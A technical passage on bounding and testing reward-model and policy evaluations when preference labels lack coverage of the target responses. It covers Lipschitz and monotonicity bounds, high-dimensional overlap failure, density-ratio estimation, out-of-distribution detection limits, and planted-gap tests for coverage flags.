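The labels alone are enough to conclude that the new policy is better as long as (1 − u)w is above 50%. If w is 60%, the unsupported share u must be below 16.7%. If w is 80%, u must be below 37.5%.

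The last column helps when the bounds no longer show which policy is better. Susmann and colleagues suggest a similar sensitivity analysis, which asks how bad the outcomes without overlap would have to be to overturn a conclusion. With 20% of traffic unsupported, the new policy is still better unless it loses more than nine in ten of the unsupported comparisons. Losing that many would be surprising if those comparisons are ordinary requests in an unfamiliar format, but it is quite possible if the policy has learned to produce nonsense that the reward model overrates.

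Sampling error widens the range further. If the 60% comes from 1,000 judged comparisons, its 95% interval is 57% to 63%, and with 10% of traffic unsupported, the overall range becomes 51% to 67%. More labels of the supported kinds would narrow the range towards 54% to 64%, but no further. If a kind of case has even a few labels, using them is usually better than assuming the worst. In the three-group example, the 50 labelled agent transcripts reduce that group's contribution to the width of the range from 10 points to about 3.

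All the bounds in this section assume that the judgments in the supported region are sound. Suppose judges preferred the new policy's answers 60% of the time in that region, but would have preferred them only 50% of the time if they had noticed the errors. With 10% of traffic unsupported, the correct range is 45% to 55%, but the developer would report 54% to 64%. Bad judgments shift both ends of the range without widening it, so the developer can't detect them from its width.

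### Assuming that preferences change gradually

Judgments of similar cases ought to narrow the range, but Manski points out that assuming the average outcome changes continuously isn't enough. Continuity implies that cases close enough to a judged one have similar average outcomes, but it doesn't determine how close they must be.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, supply the missing number by making a Lipschitz assumption:

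|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′),

where μ(x) is the expected outcome for case x, d is a measure of distance, and L is the fastest rate at which the outcome can change. For preferences, it is convenient to let μ be the log-odds that a judge picks the first response, which the Bradley–Terry model equates with the score gap. Any limit on the log-odds then converts to a probability between 0% and 100%.

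Suppose a supported comparison has log-odds of 1.5, which means that 82% of judges prefer the first response, and L is 0.5. At a distance of 2, the log-odds can differ by at most 1, so they lie between 0.5 and 2.5 and the preference probability is between 62% and 92%. At a distance of 4, the log-odds lie between −0.5 and 3.5 and the probability is between 38% and 97%, so the labels are no longer enough to tell which response people would prefer.

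With several supported comparisons, each one sets its own limits and the developer keeps the tightest:

- lower limit = the largest value of μ(xⱼ) − L × d(x, xⱼ) over the supported cases xⱼ
- upper limit = the smallest value of μ(xⱼ) + L × d(x, xⱼ) over the same cases.

A distant comparison can give a higher lower limit than a close one. If another supported comparison has log-odds of 2.5 and is 5 units from the unsupported case, the log-odds of the unsupported case must be at least 0. This raises the lower limit at distance 4 from 38% to 50%.

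Khan and colleagues prove that these formulas give the narrowest bounds the assumption allows. Unjudged cases can't tighten one another's bounds, because the path from a judged case to an unjudged one through a third case is never shorter than the direct path. The calculation therefore needs only the distances between cases, so the time it takes grows with the square of the number of cases. A general optimiser could take time proportional to the fifth power of that number.

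### Two tests with known answers

Khan and colleagues first tested the bounds on 1,299 records from a yeast dataset. A policy earned 1 for correctly guessing which of four classes a record belonged to and 0 otherwise. The logging policy never made guesses that a classifier gave a probability below 5%, but the policy they wanted to evaluate did. They drew samples of various sizes and checked how often the interval contained the true value, to within 0.01.

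| Assumption | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 41% | 0% |
| L = 2 | 60% | 10% |
| L = 3 | 65% | 97% |
| L = 5 | 71% | 98% |
| Outcome between 0 and 1 only | 75% | 99% |

L = 1 and L = 2 failed in large samples because the fitted outcome model changed faster than these values allowed, even where there were data. No valid bounds exist in that case, so the analyst can tell that L is too small. The figures for 1,000 records are low because the intervals do not account for sampling error. Khan and colleagues leave confidence intervals for the Lipschitz bounds to future work.

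The second test used 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen the featured article at random. Khan and colleagues simulated a more selective policy that showed less promising articles only to users who scored above 0.5 on a certain feature. Using only the visits consistent with that policy, they estimated the click rates of policies with lower cutoffs, for which 4.3% to 16.8% of cases lacked overlap. The fitted model's predictions were too high. Setting L = 1 is a fairly weak assumption, since it lets the chance of a click go from 0% to 100% across the full range of a single feature. Even so, the resulting bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than those based only on the limits of the outcome.

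### Why the data can't supply L

The steepest change between supported cases gives a minimum for L, but Khan and colleagues warn that the outcome may change much faster where there are no data. For instance, judges might have compared answers with different numbers of real citations, and their preferences might have changed only gradually. Replacing one real source with an invented one changes very little of the text but could change the preference a lot. The reward model's smoothness outside the labelled region can't rule this out, because it comes from the model's training and not from people.

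The distance measure raises the same problem. Doubling every distance and halving L gives identical bounds, so a value of L can be interpreted only with its distance measure. The measure also has to reflect the differences judges care about. With very many features, most cases may be so far apart that the bounds are loose.

Manski concludes that a model's failure outside the support is "inherently not detectable" from the existing data. Only a judgment about what is plausible, or new data from the region, can decide between models that fit equally well. A developer should therefore report results over a range of L, as here for the comparison with log-odds of 1.5:

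| L | Preference probability at distance 2 | Preference probability at distance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73% to 88% | 62% to 92% |
| 0.5 | 62% to 92% | 38% to 97% |
| 0.75 | 50% to 95% | 18% to 99% |
| 1 | 38% to 97% | 8% to more than 99% |

The preference for the first response is certain only if L is below 0.75 at distance 2, or below 0.375 at distance 4. Khan and colleagues recommend working backwards in this way, from the result a policy must achieve to the assumption that would guarantee it. In the Yahoo test, one policy was certain to reach a 4.5% click rate if L was at most 0.5. The analyst then has to defend only that upper limit, not an exact value of L.

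### Assuming that more is never worse

Monotonicity is the assumption that improving a feature never makes the expected outcome worse, and it requires neither L nor a distance. Suppose judges prefer answers with no factual errors to a reference answer 70% of the time, and answers with two errors 40% of the time. If errors never help, an otherwise similar answer with one error would win between 40% and 70% of the time. An answer with five errors would win at most 40% of the time, but the assumption gives no lower limit because nobody has judged answers with five or more errors.

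*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) uses both monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds to study how conferences match reviewers with papers. Two venues, one of them with 8,450 papers, had randomised part of their matching to prevent collusion. This let the researchers evaluate other ways of matching, although some of the pairs those would produce could never have occurred under the randomised matching. The monotonicity assumption was that a reviewer who had shown at least as much interest in a paper, and whose past work and subject areas matched it at least as well, would write at least as good a review. Both assumptions narrowed the bounds considerably. The results suggested that giving more weight to the similarity between a paper and the reviewer's own work improves reviews, as measured by reviewers' self-reported expertise and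 confidence.

Assuming monotonicity is risky for features that optimisation tends to exaggerate. A developer who assumed that longer answers are never worse, for example, would repeat the error of a reward model that keeps rewarding length. The assumption is more reliable for features such as factual errors, where it is hard to see why more would be better. Combining it with a Lipschitz assumption can narrow the range further, but the developer then has to solve the full optimisation problem because the simple formulas no longer apply.

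### Raising L until the conclusion fails

Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, use L to test how fragile a finding is. They compute an ordinary confidence interval where overlap is good and a worst-case Lipschitz interval where it is poor, then add the two. They raise L until the finding fails and compare that value with how quickly the outcome changes between well-covered cases. They use a high percentile of these rates, such as the 95th, because noise can make the largest one misleading.

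For example, suppose a new policy wins 60% of supported comparisons, 20% of traffic is unsupported, and each unsupported comparison is 4 units from a supported one that the new policy wins 60% of the time. As the win-rate table shows, the new policy is better overall if it wins more than 10% of the unsupported comparisons. Going from 60% to 10% is a fall of 2.6 in log-odds, so the verdict holds for any L up to 0.65. If the 95th percentile among supported comparisons is 0.3, preferences would have to change more than twice as fast outside the supported region to overturn the verdict. If it is 0.9, the developer shouldn't rely on the verdict.

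Ma and colleagues tested their method on data from a Pennsylvania experiment that randomly assigned unemployed people bonuses for finding work. Because of the random assignment, they knew the true effect in their sample of 539 people. They then simulated observational studies in which the people with the most extreme predicted effects had poor overlap. As overlap got worse, the trimmed estimate's confidence interval contained the true effect less often. With L at the 95th percentile, the worst-case interval always contained the contribution of the poorly covered people. The combined interval remained valid and was much narrower than a worst-case interval for the whole sample.

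Unlike the bounds of Khan and colleagues, their method allows for sampling error, but it assumes normally distributed noise with a known variance. The percentile is also only a guide, since it comes from the region where the outcome is already known.

### Acting on an interval

Suppose the new policy's win rate is between 48% and 68%, and the developer has to decide whether to replace the old policy, which would score 50% against itself.

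A pessimistic developer keeps the old policy, because the lower limit of 48% is below 50%. This avoids any loss but could miss a gain of 18 points. The equivalent in training is to use the lower limit of each response's reward. Unlike BSPO's fixed penalty, a Lipschitz lower limit falls gradually with distance from the judged text, by half a point per unit if L = 0.5. The policy can therefore move a little beyond that text if the gain is large enough, though it will hardly move at all if L is too high.

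Another rule is to minimise the maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the choice that would have been best in hindsight. The maximum regret is 2 points for adopting the new policy and 18 for keeping the old one, so the developer adopts the new one. Sending 90% of the traffic to the new policy and the rest to the old one lowers the maximum regret slightly, to 1.8 points.

For a straight choice between the two policies, this rule compares the middle of the range, 58%, with 50%. It would therefore also adopt a policy whose win rate could be anywhere from 10% to 92%, even though that rate could be 40 points below 50%. The rule also weights the upper and lower limits equally, which is hard to justify if optimisation selected the unsupported responses for scores that may be too high.

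The developer can also defer to people. Suppose judges compare a random sample of 100 unsupported pairs and prefer the new policy in 30 of them. Its overall win rate is then about 54%, with a range of 52% to 56% if we ignore sampling error in the supported part. That settles the question, but it requires 100 judgments and some delay. The delay may be unacceptable when a user is waiting for a single response.

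If a developer can't afford to label every kind of unsupported case, the bounds can help them decide where to start. Ma and colleagues simulated a choice between collecting data in a gap between two well-covered regions and collecting it at the outer edges. The propensity scores gave little reason to prefer either. However, the worst-case interval would be 0.10 wide after filling the gap and 0.02 wide after covering the edges, because data on both sides of the gap already limit what can happen inside it. Once they had collected the data, the trimmed estimate's interval contained the true effect in 5% of runs when they had filled the gap and 90% when they had covered the edges. The width of the worst-case interval doesn't depend on the outcomes, so a developer could make this comparison before asking judges for new labels.

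## What fails when inputs have thousands of features

The worked examples so far have used a handful of features, but a reward model's hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers, commonly 4,096. With that many features, two populations can look alike on each one and still have almost no overlap.

*Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference*, the sepsis study, cites a common rule of thumb that two groups are balanced if no feature's average differs between them by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Suppose the labelled and target populations only just meet this standard, with every feature's average 0.1 standard deviations higher in the target population. Suppose also that the features are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1.

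| Features | Accuracy of the best possible classifier | KL divergence (nats) | Target cases with a propensity score of at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.005 | 100% |
| 256 | 79% | 1.3 | 72% |
| 1,024 | 95% | 5.1 | 18% |
| 4,096 | 99.9% | 20.5 | 0.2% |

The distance between the two averages is 0.1 standard deviations times the square root of the number of features, or 6.4 standard deviations for 4,096 features. A developer who trimmed at 0.1 would drop nearly all of the target population, even though it contains no new kind of case and no judge would notice a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in one feature.

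### What strict overlap rules out

D'Amour and colleagues prove that something like this happens with any distribution. They study strict overlap, which requires every propensity score to lie between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above 0. With two populations of equal size and η = 0.1, their theorems have three consequences:

- No classifier can separate the populations with more than 90% accuracy. The best one names the more likely population for each case, and is right at most 90% of the time.
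- The KL divergence between the populations is at most 1.76 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give). The populations differ most when every case scores exactly 0.1 or 0.9. The divergence is then 0.9 log 9 + 0.1 log(1/9) = 0.8 log 9.
- Across 4,096 uncorrelated features with a variance of 1, the average difference in means is at most 0.042 standard deviations.

The third result starts from a limit on any quantity computed from the features. Its averages in the two populations can differ by at most √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) standard deviations, which is 2.67 for η = 0.1. One such quantity is a case's position along the line that joins the two populations' means. If the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, this position has a standard deviation of 1, so the means are at most 2.67 apart. With p features, the average difference per feature is therefore at most 2.67/√p, which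 is 0.67 for 16 features and 0.042 for 4,096.

These limits apply to the populations themselves, so drawing more cases from the same two populations doesn't relax them.

A reward model needs only the lower limit on the propensity score, and D'Amour and colleagues note that many of their results carry over to this one-sided overlap. Dropping the upper limit barely helps, since the same calculations then allow 94% accuracy, a 2.20-nat divergence of the target population from the labelled one, and an average difference of 0.044.

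The accuracy limit can also be used in reverse, as a quick test for large density ratios. If an overlap classifier is right on 97% of held-out cases, some target cases must have a density ratio of at least 17. Low accuracy doesn't rule out large ratios, as we saw with the missing agent transcripts.

### How soon a policy passes the limit

Suppose the starting policy wrote the labelled responses and best-of-n sampling picks the target responses. Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence between the two distributions as log n − (n − 1)/n. It passes 1.76 nats at n = 15 and 2.20 at n = 24, and reaches about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. They found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling.

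Strict overlap can fail while the divergence is still small, because the divergence is an average and strict overlap depends on the worst case. Best-of-n sampling can make a response up to n times as likely, so the 0.1 limit always holds up to n = 9 but can fail at n = 10, where the divergence is 1.4 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives bounds on several related divergences for best-of-n. One of these bounds implies that 50,000 labelled responses could have an effective sample size of 100 when the target is a best-of-1,000 policy.

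Long responses use up the allowance through small changes at each token. Suppose the old policy chooses between two words with equal probability at every token, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 57% and 43%. Each token adds about 0.01 nats of KL divergence, so a 200-token response reaches 2.0 nats. The weights degrade even faster. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* shows that when the steps are independent, the average squared density ratio for a response is the product of the averages at each step. In this example it reaches about 48 after 200 tokens, which leaves an effective sample size of 2% of the labelled responses. After 1,000 tokens, the effective share is about one in 270 million.

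These figures describe exact texts, so a developer who summarises the texts with a few features may still find good overlap.

Trimming keeps few cases when a classifier can be very accurate. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if the best classifier has accuracy A, at most a share (1 − A)/η of all cases can have scores between η and 1 − η. The best classifier gets at least a share η of those cases wrong, and these errors can't exceed its total errors. With 98% accuracy, a threshold of 0.1 therefore keeps at most 20% of cases. If the developer drops only poorly covered target cases, at most 36% of the target population can stay, by the same reasoning.

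### When a few factors carry most of the variance

The limit on average differences is so tight because the features in the example are uncorrelated. If one underlying factor, such as length, affects hundreds of features together, a difference in that factor alone can make the populations differ on all of them.

D'Amour and colleagues express this through the largest variance in any single direction. With features of variance 1, the limit on the average difference becomes

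2.67 × √(share of the total variance in the most variable direction).

If that direction carries a quarter of the variance, the average difference can be as large as 1.3 standard deviations, however many features there are. But the limit on that difference stays above zero as features are added only if a fixed number of factors carry nearly all the variance in both populations. D'Amour and colleagues call this a strong restriction.

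Text features are often highly correlated, so the exception could well apply to reward models, and a developer can compute the share without any labels. But the exception allows larger differences only along the dominant factors. In every direction, strict overlap still limits the gap between the averages to 2.67 standard deviations in that direction. If the labelled and target responses each have a standard deviation of only 0.01 in some direction, a shift of 0.05 between their averages is five standard deviations and breaks strict overlap, even though it is tiny compared with the variation in length.

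### Why almost every new case is outside the hull

A case passes King and Zeng's hull test if some weighted average of the labelled cases reproduces it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 features, new cases almost always fail this test, even when they come from the same population as the data.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly lies inside the convex hull of N earlier points if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if N is below it. As a rough guide, this threshold is about 50 points for 20 dimensions, 670,000 for 50, 10¹³ for 100 and 10⁶¹³ for 4,096.

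This happens because volume in high dimensions concentrates near the surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. In a ball of radius 1, the outermost layer of thickness 0.01 contains 3% of the volume in three dimensions, 63% in 100 and practically all in 4,096. For nearly every point, there is therefore some direction in which few others extend as far, which puts it at the edge of the data.

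The hull test works no better on real features. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected some of an image classifier's 512 features and counted how many test images were inside the hull of the training images.

| Features selected | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR) | Large photographs (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

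The first two datasets had 50,000 training images and the third had a million. The images and the classifier stay the same within each column, so the change from a reassuring result to an alarming one is due only to the number of features.

Whether the hull test works depends on the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space that contains all the data, not on the data's underlying complexity. In another of their experiments, the data lay along a single curve that wound through many dimensions, and the test still failed.

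The test is useless when there are more features than labelled cases. In three dimensions, the hull of three points is a flat triangle, and a new point would have to lie exactly on it to count as inside. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) makes this point in general. The 50 labelled agent transcripts in the earlier example would have the same problem with 4,096 features.

Distance to the hull provides some information beyond whether a case is inside it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compared ordinary CIFAR images with versions whose pixels were randomly shuffled. Test images fell outside the training hull in both cases, but the ordinary ones were much closer to it. A developer could therefore measure how far held-out labelled cases are from the hull and flag only target cases that are farther away.

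### Distances that hardly vary

That remedy works only if unsupported cases are noticeably farther away, and in high dimensions they may not be. In 4,096 dimensions, the distance between two independent points from a standard normal distribution averages about √(2 × 4,096), or 90.5, with a standard deviation of only about 1. Even the nearest of 100,000 labelled cases would be about 87 away from a new case.

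Suppose a target case is ordinary except that one feature, such as whether its sources exist, is four standard deviations from the mean. Its typical distance from a labelled case rises from 90.5 to 90.6, too small a change for a nearest-neighbour check to separate from chance variation. The Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness, because the unusual feature adds only 15 to a squared distance that averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. An overlap classifier could still learn to use that feature if unusual values of it appear often enough in the target sample.

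The Lipschitz bounds of Khan and colleagues also widen with distance. If a supported comparison has log-odds of 1.5 and the target comparison is 90 units away, the bound shows which response people prefer only if L is below about 0.017. At the earlier value of 0.5, the log-odds could be anywhere from about −44 to 47.

The small value of L is a problem because it limits how much any single feature can matter. The number itself depends on the scale of the distances, since dividing every distance by 64 would allow L to be 64 times larger. With L = 0.017, a change of four standard deviations in one feature can move the log-odds by at most 0.07, or a preference from 50% to 52%. That limit is too low for a feature recording whether an answer's sources are real. Letting that feature move the log-odds by 1.5 requires L = 0.375, and the range at a distance of 90 is then 34 either side. So the developer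 must either assume that no single feature matters much or accept a bound too wide to be useful.

Giving each feature its own limit avoids this dilemma, but the developer has to know which features can affect preferences. If only 20 of the 4,096 can, two typical cases are 6.3 apart on those 20, and L can be as high as 0.24.

### Estimating a density ratio across a wide gap

The propensity score needs no distance measure, but a classifier can separate two populations almost perfectly and still estimate the ratio of their densities badly. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this the density-chasm problem and reports it whenever the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. The example with 4,096 slightly shifted features just reaches that level.

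This happens because the training loss barely changes once the estimated log-ratio is large. For a target case, the loss is 0.00005 at an estimate of 10 and 0.000000002 at an estimate of 20. That difference is too small to have much effect on training, although the first estimate implies a density ratio of 22,000 and the second 485 million. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) describes the same effect as a loss surface that flattens as the populations move apart.

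More data helps very slowly. Rhodes and colleagues tested the simplest case they could. They used two normal distributions with the same mean and very different spreads, and a model of the correct form with one unknown parameter. With 10,000 samples, the estimate of that parameter was still far from the truth, and increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

Rhodes and colleagues build a chain of intermediate populations, train a classifier for each neighbouring pair, and multiply the ratios the classifiers estimate. In the example with 4,096 features, the total shift of 6.4 standard deviations could be split into eight steps of 0.8. The best possible classifier for each step would be right only 66% of the time, so it would have plenty of hard cases to learn from. The developer can, for example, make an intermediate case by taking some feature values from a labelled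 case and the rest from a target case. But each classifier trains on only one stretch of the chain, while the developer needs all eight to be accurate on the same case. Rhodes and colleagues found that this mismatch caused no problems in their experiments, but they think it needs more study.

Transforming the features first doesn't work if the transformation is reversible. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) points out that such a transformation can't bring the populations closer together.

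Even a perfect estimate of the ratio would be of limited use for weighting. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* reports that the sample needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence. At a divergence of 20.5, that is about e^20.5, or 800 million, labelled cases. A rough estimate is enough for trimming, because ratios of 22,000 and 485 million are both far above any sensible cutoff.

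### When a detector can learn from labelled cases alone

A more basic question is whether any algorithm can detect OOD inputs after seeing only familiar data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call detection learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best possible error as its familiar sample grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar populations in a given set. They prove that no algorithm can do this if the set includes every possible pair. Restricting the set to pairs that don't overlap doesn't always make detection learnable. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, it does so only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of texts up to a fixed length is finite, but far too large for this result to be very reassuring. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect a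 detector that works everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a lower bound on a detector's worst-case error. If a share α of cases is unfamiliar and we know only that the familiar and unfamiliar populations don't overlap, every learning rule has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) on some pair of populations. With 5% unfamiliar cases, that bound is 4.75%, only slightly below the 5% error of a detector that never gives a warning.

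They then look for assumptions that make detection possible:

| What the developer knows, besides no overlap | Can an algorithm eventually succeed? | Is there a sample size that always suffices? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | No | No |
| The populations are at least a known distance τ apart | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| One population's density changes at a limited, known rate | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
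| The familiar region is convex | Not with two or more features | No |
| The familiar region is convex and its population has a density | Yes | No |

The algorithm for the second row accepts any case within τ of a labelled one. It never accepts an unfamiliar case, because none is that close. The convex-hull test works for the last row but fails for the fourth, because nearly all of a population's cases can lie on the boundary of a convex region. For example, if 99% of familiar cases lie on a circle and 1% lie inside it, the hull of any finite sample contains at most about 1% of the population.

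These results are encouraging for two or three features, but with thousands of features, a sample size that always suffices can be too large to collect. Suppose the familiar cases fill a ball in 4,096 dimensions and τ is half its radius. Each labelled case then covers at most 2⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶ of the ball's volume, so covering most of the ball takes about 10¹²³³ labelled cases.

The labels can't determine the distance τ, just as they can't determine L. No useful value of τ is correct if an answer with an invented source is almost identical to one with a real source.

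### Why reward models often succeed anyway

Experiments by Aouad and colleagues showed gains on unseen prompts, so reward models clearly work on texts that fail these tests. Balestriero and colleagues make the same argument about image classifiers, which reach superhuman accuracy even though almost every test image is outside the training hull. Being outside the hull therefore can't be a good predictor of error.

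The KL divergence doesn't predict error reliably either. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied a form of RLHF that rewards varied output and doesn't penalise moving away from the starting model. In models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the divergence grew steadily without an immediate collapse, but at 2.8 billion parameters, similar divergences came with severe over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues warn against using the divergence to compare optimisation methods, because a policy can change a lot in ways that don't affect the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially.

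This reply is right about raw features. A developer who finds no overlap across 4,096 of them has learned very little about whether the scores are wrong. The usual explanation for the success is that preferences depend on far fewer features than the text contains. Suppose only 20 of the 4,096 slightly shifted features matter to judges. On those 20, the best classifier tells the two populations apart only 59% of the time and the KL divergence is 0.1 nats. The populations therefore overlap well, and the same labels support the target scores.

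D'Amour and colleagues describe a version of this exchange in causal inference. If a treatment has the same effect on everyone, the analyst needs overlap in only part of the population and can apply the estimate to the rest. The equivalent for a reward model is to assume, for instance, that correctness is worth the same in a legal document as in an agent transcript. Comparisons of legal documents then determine its value in both.

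We can't check that assumption with the labels we have. If no labelled answer invents a source, a reward function that takes 3 points off for invented sources and one that ignores them will fit the comparisons and predict held-out pairs equally well. So we can't tell from these labels whether 20 features are important or 21.

Held-out accuracy is the main evidence for generalisation, but it doesn't measure accuracy on new kinds of input. In the hull experiments, the test images came from the same populations as the training images and fell outside the hull only because they had so many features. A response of a kind that nobody has judged would also fall outside, so the hull test can't distinguish the two cases. The success of reward models on held-out texts therefore shows that these tests raise false alarms in high dimensions, but it isn't evidence that scores for new kinds of response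 are sound.

### What a shorter list of features gains and hides

Every tool in this section works better with fewer features. With 20 features instead of 4,096, a Lipschitz bound can still be informative at a typical distance even if it allows a change of four standard deviations in one feature to move a preference from 50% to 72%. The density ratio is easy to estimate, and trimming no longer discards almost everything.

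The sepsis researchers needed such a reduction even though they had far fewer features than a language model has. When they matched patients on 44 features, one group had a single ward patient and 65 intensive-care patients, and no version of the matching balanced the two sides. Before looking at the data, they had asked experts which features mattered and sorted the features into three tiers of importance. They defined their final study population by setting limits on only a few of the most important features, such as a blood test and a score for severity of illness.

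Choosing the features first matters because almost any reduction makes overlap look better, whether or not the support has improved. Selecting 10 features at random put 90% or more of the test images inside the training hull. Balestriero and colleagues also used eight popular methods to draw the corners of an eight-dimensional cube in two dimensions. Every corner of a cube is outside the hull of the others, but the drawings made many corners look surrounded.

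Automatic compression is particularly risky for rare behaviour. Principal component analysis, for example, keeps the directions in which the data vary most, so fitting it to the labelled responses drops any feature that never varies among them. Fitting it to both populations helps only if the new behaviour is common enough to produce variance comparable to that from length and topic.

D'Amour and colleagues suggest changing the features instead of dropping cases, provided unconfoundedness still holds without the information removed. Judges can settle that for a single habit, such as an opening word, but nobody has tested it for the thousands of unnamed directions in a hidden state. A favourable overlap result for 20 chosen features therefore holds only if judges would ignore everything else.

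## Testing whether a coverage flag can be trusted

A coverage flag is any rule that marks cases as unsupported, whether it uses a propensity score, a distance or a token test. Its features and thresholds depend on judgment calls that the existing labels can't confirm, so anyone deciding whether to adopt a flag should first try it on cases where the right answer is known.

### Planting a gap

A developer can create such cases by removing labels on purpose. Suppose there are 50,000 labelled comparisons, 4,000 of them about legal documents. The developer then takes these steps:

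1. Set aside 1,000 legal comparisons and 1,000 others for testing.
2. Train a reward model on the remaining 45,000 non-legal comparisons, and rebuild the flag from the same data, including its threshold.
3. Train a second reward model on 45,000 comparisons drawn at random from everything not set aside, including legal ones.
4. Run the flag on both test sets, and compare the two models' accuracy on the legal one.

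The same test works for a language, a group of judges or a combination of attributes. Removing only the comparisons between short and long answers shows whether the flag depends on pairs or just on single responses. Any flag based only on the text will fail when every lawyer's labels are removed. Both models should start from a language model with no earlier preference training, because that training might already have included legal documents.

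Comparing the two reward models shows whether the missing labels make the first one less accurate. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) left groups of images out of training in 50 set-ups, and the classifier did not become significantly worse on the missing group in any of them. If both reward models score 71% on legal comparisons, the test shows only whether the flag detects missing labels. If the first scores 58% and the second 71%, the missing labels lower the score by 13 points, and the developer can check whether the extra errors are mostly in flagged cases. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found such losses in reward models when they removed all the mismatched prompts.

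Plumb and colleagues produced reliable failures by giving the chosen groups wrong labels instead. That method doesn't work for testing a coverage flag, because a mislabelled case has still been judged, so the flag should not mark it.

Success on artificial gaps may not carry over to real ones. Plumb and colleagues tested four methods for finding groups of errors. The best one found 88% of the planted groups in synthetic images but only 48% in photographs, where the standard for success was looser. The methods also did worse when a model had several weak spots, and most did worse on narrowly defined ones. A developer should therefore plant several gaps at once and make some of them narrow.

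If a flag finds all 20 planted gaps, we can be 95% confident that it would find at least 86% of similar gaps. But the developer plants a gap by removing labels, so they can't plant one for something the labels never covered, such as invented citations if no judge has ever seen one. Finding the planted gaps therefore isn't enough to accept a flag, though missing them is a good reason to reject it.

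### Two controls

A flag that marked every case would find every planted gap, so the test needs two kinds of case that the flag should pass.

The first test uses cases that the training data covers well but on which people disagree. The developer could take 200 pairs of a well-labelled kind that split ten judges about evenly, and 200 on which nearly all the judges agreed. If the flag marks 5% of the clear pairs and 60% of the split ones, it is measuring doubt rather than coverage. The developer has to draw these pairs from the data before any filter removes near-ties.

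The second is harmless novelty, such as a new opening phrase or page layout that judges have shown they don't care about. The developer should also check that the reward model is as accurate on these cases as on familiar ones. If it isn't, as with the translated summaries described earlier, the flag points to a real fault even though support isn't missing.

This second control shows the effect of false alarms. If 20% of traffic is new but harmless and the flag marks 40% of it, the developer would needlessly withhold scores from 8% of all traffic. If 1% of traffic is unsupported and the flag catches 90% of that, only about one warning in ten is correct.

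### Why held-out accuracy misses the gap

Held-out comparisons come from the labelled population, so they include no cases of a kind that nobody judged. A reward model could be wrong about every such case without losing any held-out accuracy.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how much a reward model's accuracy can change on another dataset. A model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 79.3% on held-out HelpSteer3 comparisons and 61.0% on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. A model trained on the HH-RLHF data scored only 72.6% on that same HH-RLHF test, so about 7 of the 18 points reflect a harder or noisier test. The other 12 come from training on different data. Missing coverage is one possible reason, but the two datasets also used different labelling procedures. Across all the pairs of datasets, training on a different dataset from the one tested lowered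 accuracy by an average of 5.2 points.

A reward model with higher held-out accuracy can be less accurate on a different dataset. Le and colleagues also trained reward models on HelpSteer3 comparisons labelled by a smaller model. The standard method scored 75.7% on HelpSteer3 and 54.4% on HH-RLHF, while a variant that encouraged confident predictions scored 71.9% and 61.0%.

### Risk-coverage curves

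A risk-coverage curve shows how much a flag reduces errors as it rejects more cases. "Coverage" here means the share of cases accepted, not the presence of labels. "Risk" is the error rate among the accepted cases, which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls the selective risk. To draw the curve, the developer sorts labelled target cases from lowest to highest warning score, accepts them in that order, and plots the error rate at each point. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules, points out that rejecting cases at random gives a flat line at the overall error rate. A useful flag's curve has to fall below that line.

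For coverage flags, the ordinary curve can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the developer has 1,000 target pairs:

- 450 are supported and clear, with 90% of judges preferring the same response.
- 450 are supported but closer, with 70% preferring the same response.
- 100 are unsupported, with 80% preferring the same response.

The reward model always picks the majority's choice in the supported pairs, so a randomly chosen judge disagrees with it 10% of the time on clear pairs and 30% on closer ones. On the unsupported pairs, a judge disagrees with it 45% of the time. Always picking the majority's choice there would reduce that to 20%, so the excess error is 25 points.

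| Order of rejection | Error, 900 accepted | Error, 550 accepted | Excess error, 550 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.5% | 22.5% | 2.5 points |
| Unsupported pairs first (a perfect coverage flag) | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
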